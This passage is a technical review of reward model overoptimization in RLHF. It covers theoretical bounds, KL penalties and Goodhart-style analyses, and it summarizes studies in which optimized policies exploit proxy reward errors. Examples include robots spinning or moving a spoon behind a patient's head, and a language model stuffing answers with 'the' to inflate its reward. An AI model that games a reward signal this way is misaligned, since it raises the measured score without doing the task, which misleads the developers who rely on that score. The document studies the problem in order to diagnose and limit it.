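### How far optimization can multiply an error

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes response y, and let π(y) be the probability that the optimized policy writes it. Let e(y) be the size of the difference between the proxy and gold rewards of y, and let ε be the average of e(y) over responses from the starting policy. Then

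error after optimization = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)] × e(y) ≤ C × ε,

where C is the largest value of the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y).

Best-of-N sampling can return y only if y is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N × π₀(y), so C is at most N. With an average error of 0.01 and N = 1,000, the error after optimization can be as large as 10.

The same limit applies to the gold reward lost in best-of-N sampling. If the response with the highest proxy reward among the N draws is not the one with the highest gold reward, the loss is at most the sum of the errors on those two responses. That sum is at most the total error on all N draws, which averages Nε.

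Best-of-n sampling can multiply a reward model's average error by at most n, and errors concentrated on rare responses come close to this limit. Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 10. Its average error is 0.01, and these responses lower its held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws at least one of them 63% of the time and then usually picks one, so the average error of the chosen response is about 6.3. If the model instead overrates one response in 100,000 by 1,000, its average error is still 0.01, but the average error of the chosen response is about 9.95.

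Errors spread evenly across responses do almost no harm. Suppose gold rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent Gaussian noise with the same average size of 0.01. The response it ranks highest out of 1,000 then scores about 3.2 above the mean on average, and only about 0.0005 of that is noise. The average size of the error on the selected response is still about 0.01, compared with 6.3 for the model that overrates one response in 1,000 by 10.

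### Coverage and uniform error

The largest density ratio can be a pessimistic measure if only a few responses reach it. Theorists often use a coverage coefficient instead, which averages the density ratio over the optimized policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

error after optimization ≤ √(coverage coefficient × average squared error before optimization).

For best-of-N sampling with many distinct responses, the coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. At N = 1,000, the root-mean-square error can therefore grow by a factor of up to 22. In the example with one response in 1,000 overrated by 10, the root-mean-square error is 0.32 and the bound is 7.1, close to the actual 6.3.

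A better alignment algorithm can't entirely remove the problem if the reward model stays the same. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret for every alignment algorithm, given the reward model's squared error. The bound depends on how well the starting policy covers the policy the developer hopes to match.

If the reward model were within 0.01 of the gold reward on every possible response, the policy with the highest proxy reward would fall at most 0.02 short of the best achievable gold reward, whatever the density ratio. But a test set doesn't measure the largest error over all possible responses. Suppose 10,000 test pairs contain no badly overrated response, and the test would have revealed any that were there. At 95% confidence, such responses could still make up 0.015% of the starting policy's output. At that rate, best-of-1,000 sampling would draw at least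 one of them 14% of the time.

Developers can instead use an optimizer to search for errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained one language model to write a response and a second to write an alternative that makes an ensemble of preference models disagree about which is better. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, the trained models produced more comparisons that the ensemble ordered wrongly. Formenti et al. recommend sending such comparisons to annotators, and acknowledge that the method misses errors that every model in the ensemble shares.

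### What a KL penalty changes

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a reward model's error relates to the regret of the resulting policy. Its main result, as summarized in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), is that under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, even when the size of the error is known.

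In the density-ratio inequality, C is at most 1/p if the starting policy gives every possible response a probability of at least p, so a small enough average error guarantees a small loss. But a language model that gives each token a probability of 50% writes any particular 100-token response with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Guaranteeing a small loss would then require a smaller average error than is achievable with any dataset.

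A KL penalty limits the density ratio. With penalty strength β, the ratio is proportional to exp(reward/β), so if proxy rewards span a range B, it is at most e^(B/β). For B = 10, this bound is about 7.4 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 1.

Suppose one response in a million is nonsense that has a gold reward of −10 but gets +10 from the reward model. All other responses have proxy and gold rewards near 0. The average error is about 0.00002, and held-out accuracy barely changes. The table shows the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward.

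| Penalty strength β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of nonsense | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.015% | −0.0015 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.2% | −0.22 |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 62% | −6.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 99.8% | −10.0 |

A strong penalty makes the error harmless, but halving the penalty coefficient β from 1 to 0.5 turns nearly all of the output into nonsense. The threshold is around β = 10/ln(1,000,000), or 0.72. A developer can't calculate it without knowing how rare the worst errors are and how highly the reward model scores them. The penalty also holds back useful changes, because it applies to rare good responses as well as rare bad ones.

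### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama trace part of the problem to the limited class of reward models that training can choose from. Even with unlimited data, training only finds the best model in the class for pairs from the starting policy. If no model in the class matches human preferences exactly, a different model may be better for pairs from the current policy, in which case the standard method converges to the wrong one. If the class contains the true reward, this problem disappears, but data on rare responses are still scarce.

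They correct for the shift without new labels, by weighting each training pair by

w = [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] × [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)].

Pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce count for more. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's log-loss exceeds c, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess log-loss on the current policy's pairs ≤ 4W × Rad + W c √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where the excess is measured against the best model in the class and Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the class of reward differences.

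For best-of-N sampling, W can be as large as N², because the weight multiplies two density ratios. With n = 278,496 (the number of pairs in the experiments), c = 5 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound alone is 0.026W nats. Once W is above 27, which can happen from N = 6, this term exceeds 0.69 nats, the loss of a model that always predicts 50%. The theorem proves that the method converges, but its bound is too loose to be useful for strong optimization.

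The experiments with language models used a much weaker correction than the theorem uses. Because raw weights vary enormously, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e⁵⁰ into 1.05. After every 100,000 samples, they also retrained the reward model, reset part of the optimizer, and measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

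An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled the training pairs. On Reddit summaries, three rounds of this procedure raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Single runs with three other policies gained 9 to 28 points over standard reinforcement learning. On a chatbot dataset the gains were only about 3 points.

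An ablation suggests that the new KL reference accounts for much of the improvement. In a single run on summaries, standard PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. That share is uncertain because results vary between runs, and standard PPO scored 64.4% in a separate set of runs on the same task. The method used the raw weights only on a two-dimensional toy problem, with a reward model of four hidden units, where it came close to the optimal policy.

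### Accurate reward models and failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a gap between accuracy and policy quality in simulated robot control. They generated recorded movements of varying quality, paired them, and used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. They trained small neural networks on 52,326 pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

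| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun at high speed. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the spinning was far faster than any movement in that data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, so a reward for moving further in that direction fitted the comparisons almost as well as a reward for being close to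 the mouth.

The data covered less than the number of pairs suggests. A set of 324 movements yields 52,326 pairs, and the 1,770 test pairs came from only 60 movements. The test movements came from the same source as the training movements, so they had the same gaps.

Higher test accuracy didn't reliably help. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also penalized the policy's KL divergence from the training data, estimated with a second network, but performance got worse because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too. Their reward models had no pretraining and read a short list of sensor values, so the failure rates don't carry over to language models.

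### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the result of optimizing a language model against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the gain in gold reward from optimizing a policy against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

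The correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty, so a linear relation explains about 57% and 41% of the variation. Wen and colleagues call this weak. The design probably strengthened the correlation, because the ten models differed only in label noise. Models that differ in size, data or training method can make different kinds of mistakes at the same accuracy.

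The test pairs that best predicted policy quality depended on the strength of optimization. For best-of-N sampling, accuracy was most predictive on pairs with a preferred response from the middle of the gold ranking and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs that compared high-ranking responses with middling ones. This fits the fact that PPO pushes the policy further towards the top of the ranking. Expected calibration error barely predicted policy quality, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

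They also calculated what accuracy would imply if the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They solved the equations numerically, but there is a simple formula. If s is the share of a proxy gain that is also a gold gain, then s = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)). An accuracy of 70% gives s = 35%, and 90% gives 90%. Under this model, optimizing the proxy never lowers gold reward. In the experiments, gold reward hardly fell when one reward model served as the gold standard. When another did, it fell for nearly every proxy, even though accuracy was similar. Independent noise therefore can't be the only source of error.

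Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 language models with under a billion parameters to answer factual questions, using separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. Policies trained with reward models of intermediate accuracy did best on all three.

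Several features of the study weaken this claim. The reward models that graded the policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than the best ones used in training (69%, 77% and 70%), so grading errors may have determined which policy scored highest. The less accurate reward models had also trained for fewer steps, so accuracy was confounded with training time. Choosing the best policy from many candidates also biases the result. If 20 reward models led to equally good policies, the most accurate one would produce the top-scoring policy by chance only one time in 20. Chen and colleagues list the single dataset, the small policies and the single reward model architecture as limitations.

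Reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. Proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with one reward model, but its average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed with the other.

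*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce better policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The size of the reward model was a better predictor. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

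### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Reward models can also fail without overrating any response. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that an accurate reward model can make training very slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy usually writes. They measure how much the rewards differ by their variance over the policy's own responses, and prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order (variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

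Moving the rewards closer together without changing their order doesn't affect accuracy but can slow training, so a perfectly accurate model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. This doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The experiments used an existing reward model as the gold standard and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept the gold model's ordering but compressed its rewards.

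| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Compressed gold rewards | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Among the five learned models, those that were more accurate on the dataset's responses were generally less accurate on the policy's own. A developer who used UltraFeedback as the test set would choose the last of the five, which was the worst at ranking the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that models with this combination guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without improving its answers.

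Gold reward rose much more slowly under the compressed model than under less accurate models. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only six reward models, and one, the compressed model, was built to separate accuracy from variance. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall.

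The best reward model also depended on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the most accurate one was not always the best. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the gain did not carry over to gold reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a similar idea in a test score that weights each wrongly ordered pair by how much it would harm policy gradient training. Under this analysis, some errors are harmless and a few help. Across datasets and three families of language model, this harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

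## Theoretical derivations of the overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues chose their two laws for their fit to the data. The laws describe how gold reward rises with d = √K and later falls, but they don't explain the rise or the fall. Later papers derive pieces of the curve from assumptions about rewards and errors. They agree on why gold reward rises with √K but disagree about the fall, and none of them derives the fitted β terms from an error model.

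### Why the gain grows with √K

Suppose that gold reward R has mean μ under the starting policy and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that for every t > 0

E₀[exp(t(R − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

Here E₀ is the average over the starting policy's responses. The condition says roughly that very high rewards are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality of information theory states that, for any function f and any policy at KL divergence K from the start, the policy's average of f is at most K + ln E₀[exp(f)]. Taking f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives

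gain in gold reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. Aouad and colleagues, who use this argument, trace the √K to a 2016 paper by Russo and Zou on selection bias in data analysis. The proof doesn't involve the reward model, so the bound also covers a policy optimized directly against gold reward. If gold reward is Gaussian, multiplying each response's starting probability by exp(tR) attains the bound.

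Gao and colleagues scaled their gold rewards to unit variance. With σ = 1, the bound is √2 × d, so a best-of-N law that held all the way down to d = 0 would need α to be at most √2, or 1.41. An exact check isn't possible without printed values for the fitted α. With a perfect reward model and Gaussian gold rewards, best-of-N sampling gains 1.28d at N = 2 and 1.35d at N = 60,000, so an imperfect reward model should have an α clearly below √2. A fitted value above √2 would mean that the premise fails.

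The premise can fail even when the variance is 1. If one response in 100 has a gold reward of 10 and the rest have 0, the standard deviation is about 1, but a policy that always writes the good response gains 9.9 at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. With σ = 1, the formula limits the gain to 3.0, which is too low because the sub-Gaussian parameter here is about 3.3. Real gold rewards seem less prone to this failure. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

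Best-of-N experiments also use a formula for K, ln N − (N − 1)/N, instead of measuring it. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, so the true K can be smaller. This doesn't affect the test of α, because a gain that is at most √(2K) for the true K is also below √(2K) for a larger K.

The bound contradicts the reinforcement learning law at small distances. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, d(α − β ln d) exceeds √2 × d whenever K is below 0.19 nats. Gao and colleagues expected their formula to fail near the origin, and the bound shows how far from the origin the failure extends.

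### Gaussian errors and the shortfall

A real reward model delivers less than σ√(2K) because some of the optimization selects for its errors. Gao and colleagues work this out for the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent error and both are Gaussian. Among responses with proxy reward c,

average gold reward = E[gold] + (c − E[proxy]) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

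If the gold reward and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the gold reward, then on average two thirds of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proves that this also holds approximately for any independent error confined to a narrow range. The effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

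This is the only derivation in which held-out accuracy determines the curve. As the previous section showed for independent Gaussian noise, accuracy determines what share of a proxy gain is real. The square root of that share is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, and the gold gain of the best policy with budget K is the correlation times σ√(2K). The predicted α is therefore √2 times the correlation. For best-of-N sampling, α is a little lower.

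| Accuracy on gold labels | Share of proxy gain that is real | Predicted α, ideal policy | Gold gain from best-of-1,000 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.83 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 65% | 1.14 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.34 | 3.1 |

The prediction does not fit the reinforcement learning data well. Larger reward models generally learned faster from the same comparisons, so α should have risen with their size, yet a single α fitted all of them and only β changed. The formula also makes gold reward rise indefinitely with proxy reward, but the measured gold reward declined. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or another mechanism is involved. They attribute most of the β term to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range that the reward model learned from. This explains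 qualitatively why β shrinks as reward models grow, but they derive no formula for it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the outcome of optimizing a proxy reward can depend on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

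Suppose the share of the starting policy's responses with proxy reward above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87. One response in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A new policy that scores this high once in 1,000 responses, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the starting policy, but its average proxy reward is 15 higher. If the reward were sub-Gaussian with the same spread, the gain at this divergence would be at most 0.17. If the extreme scores are errors, the average gold reward barely changes, because 99.9% of the output is the same as before.

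By contrast, if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then average gold reward grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. The printed proof assumes this conclusion in its last step, but a direct argument works when the tails fall faster than every exponential. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(λ × proxy), where λ rises as the penalty shrinks. This weight splits into a factor for gold reward and a factor for error. Because the two are independent, raising λ increases average gold reward exactly as if there were no error.

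Kwa and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a policy that accepts any response with a proxy reward above a threshold. As the threshold rises, average gold reward goes to infinity if the error is light-tailed. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed compared with gold reward, the average returns to its starting value, because a very high proxy reward is then almost always the result of a huge error.

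They tested the best-of-N version on artificial distributions. In most cases, gold reward had twice the spread of the error. N ran from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. With Gaussian error, gold reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose and then fell in five of six cases, with the fall starting at N of about 100 to 1,000, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats. They place the sixth peak near N = 100,000, which is outside the stated range. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, gold reward never rose much. The peak positions are rough because each setting had only 100 trials, but the rise and fall resemble Gao and colleagues' curves.

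The resemblance has a limit, because errors independent of gold reward can't push its average below the starting level. Whatever the error's distribution, a response with a higher gold reward is at least as likely to exceed a given proxy threshold. Responses above the threshold therefore have an average gold reward no lower than that of all responses. The same holds for best-of-N sampling and exponential reweighting, since both favour higher proxy scores. The fitted best-of-N law falls below the starting level once d exceeds α/β, which requires errors that depend on gold reward.

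Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly Gaussian, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These tests measured proxy reward, so they support light-tailed error only indirectly, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

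They could still produce the failure on purpose by training a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO. The proxy reward was the score from a reward model, treated as the gold standard, plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near 0.5 nats, but the policy filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

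Kwa and colleagues explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed by errors that depend on gold reward. They give an example in which this dependence can produce a decline even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of gold reward. Gold reward is a standard Gaussian, and the reward model is exact except when gold reward lies between −1 and 1, where it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then belong mostly to responses in this middle range that received large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say that the average gold reward of responses above a proxy-reward threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. They are right that it stays finite, but it tends to 1, because the better responses in the middle range need less noise to pass the threshold. The average rises to about 0.74 at a threshold of 1, falls to 0.32 near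 4, and then slowly rises again.

### Policies that run into a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fall in gold reward without assuming random errors. They study decision problems with finitely many states and actions and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a convex shape with flat faces, and expected reward is a linear function on it. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the direction in which proxy reward rises fastest. If this is less than 90° from the direction in which gold reward rises fastest, gold reward rises at first. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and gold reward may then fall.

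A single prompt with three possible answers is enough to show this. The starting policy writes each answer a third of the time.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Start | When C disappears | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 33% | 56% | 100% |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 44% | 0% |
| C | 0 | −1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Average gold reward | | | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

At first the policy replaces C with both A and B, which raises gold reward. Once C is gone, the policy can increase the proxy reward only by replacing B with A, and gold reward falls back to zero. The proxy orders two of the three pairs correctly, and its one mistake is between the two answers it rates highest.

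To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues built small environments, including grid worlds, regular trees and decision problems with random transitions, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. Gold reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The drop was less likely when the two rewards pointed in similar directions. The percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is weak evidence about learned reward models.

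They also derive a stopping rule. If the angle between proxy and gold reward is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. In the example θ is 41°, so the limit is 49°. The path turns by 79° when C disappears, so the rule stops training at the peak. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it can stop training too early, which on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

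The angle θ plays the same role as accuracy in the Gaussian model. For one prompt with many equally likely responses and Gaussian rewards and errors, θ equals 180° times the error rate on gold labels. A reward model with 70% accuracy then has an angle of 54°, and the rule allows a turn of 36°. A language model's responses are far from equally likely, but the angle gives every possible string the same weight, and nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no annotator ever compared.

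In this account, the path consists of straight segments, and gold reward changes direction at corners whose positions depend on the environment. A KL or entropy penalty keeps some probability on every response and smooths the corners. Neither version produces a universal curve in d.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one for the highest gold reward that any policy can reach. They imagine a large universe of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from one Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses admissible. A dataset contains M comparisons (the n of earlier sections) between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. For any policy that uses these data within a KL budget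 K,

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the bound derived above. For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Since the rewards are independent, the data give no information about responses outside the comparisons, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible. The expected maximum of m Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm covers prompts with no admissible compared response.

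With p = 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 limit it to 4.2. To use the data fully, the budget K should grow as ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-N sampling, K is about ln N − 1, so N should increase in proportion to M.

A matching construction shows that the bound has the right form. It compares every pair among √(2M) responses once, which uses about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K of the admissible responses and keeps the best. When both K and p√(2M) are large, the gain approaches σ√(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). The square root inside the logarithm lowers the gain by at most a factor of about √2. With Bradley–Terry labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins does almost as well once there are enough responses.

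In this model, gold reward levels off and never falls. The proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's proxy gain equals its gold gain on average, and a larger budget can't hurt. Gold reward plateaus because the starting policy writes only compared responses whenever one is admissible. Once the policy always picks the best of them, more KL divergence can't raise the reward further. Aouad and colleagues warn that increasing K faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimization, but their theorem implies only that the extra budget brings no further gain.

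Their best-of-N experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, tested the dependence on M. They fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to the peak gold rewards of proxies trained on different numbers of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy the results were

| Predicted growth with M | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
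| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They can't distinguish between the first two rows, ln M and √(ln M), because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a straight line in √(ln M) reproduces 99.8% of the variation in ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for √(ln M). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) had a statistically significant advantage. With the 4-billion-parameter proxy and exponential reweighting in place of best-of-N, its R² was 0.970 against 0.963 for ln M. With noisy labels, the advantage for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy under reweighting was not significant. The overall fit got worse as the proxies grew, with R² falling from 0.992 to 0.972 under best-of-N.

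The good fit is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Neither the 128 evaluation prompts nor the responses to them appeared in training. If every response's reward were independent of the others, as the theory assumes, the training comparisons would carry no information about these responses and the gain would be zero. The measured gains must come from the proxy's ability to generalize from one response to another, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts, but they don't derive or estimate it. The bound on M can also fail when rewards share structure. If gold reward were a weighted sum of ten known features, a few thousand comparisons would be enough to estimate the weights accurately, and the policy could then gain nearly σ√(2K) at any K.

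The gold rewards in the experiment come from a model, so the law remains untested on human judgments. The rewards also aren't Gaussian, with a skewness of −0.75 on the creative-writing prompt. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and more general reward distributions as future work.

### What the fitted fall requires

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, average gold reward under best-of-N sampling either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as N grows. The theorem is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 80th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average gold reward is then 0.10 at N = 1, 0.27 at N = 5, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.99 at N = 5,000, so it changes direction twice.

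The theorem does hold if gold reward itself rises and falls only once as proxy score increases, but then the fall in the curve comes from the fall already assumed. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the peak therefore needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold rewards.

The best-of-N law follows from an assumption of the same kind. Suppose that proxy score z is a standard Gaussian under the starting policy and that responses with score z have an average gold reward of az − b(z² − 1). Weighting responses by exp(λz) shifts the mean of z to λ and costs λ²/2 nats. Average gold reward becomes aλ − bλ², and since λ = √2 × d,

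gold reward = √2 a d − 2b d².

This is the fitted law with α = √2a and β = 2b. Best-of-N sampling, the method the law describes, gives a similar but not identical curve. The human-rating study by Choi, Nam and Lee uses an expansion of the same form for small K. In each case the −βd² term comes from the curvature of gold reward as a function of proxy score, and that curvature has to be measured.

Held-out accuracy changes little with this curvature. The table fixes a at 0.588, the value for 70% accuracy in the Gaussian model, and varies b. Gold reward has unit variance, and the part of it that the proxy score doesn't explain is independent Gaussian noise.

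| b | β | Accuracy on gold labels | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Highest gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70.0% | No peak | No limit |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 70.0% | 17.3 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.9% | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 69.8% | 1.1 | 0.43 |

At this accuracy, a test set of 10,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, which is too large to distinguish these four reward models. Accuracy depends mostly on *a*, because a downward bend at high scores goes with a steeper slope at low scores, and the two effects nearly cancel over random pairs, whereas optimization involves only the high scores.

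The quadratic calculation doesn't explain the reinforcement learning curve. Exponential reweighting is the exact solution of KL-penalized training, so the same assumption predicts a −βd² term, but Gao and colleagues measured −βd ln d. They also tried the family d(α − βd^γ), in which γ = 1 is the best-of-N law, and the best fits had a small γ, which is nearly the logarithmic form. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same gold reward, and Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither proxy nor gold reward. A derivation of the reinforcement learning law would have to describe which policy changes the KL divergence comes from during training, and none of these papers does.
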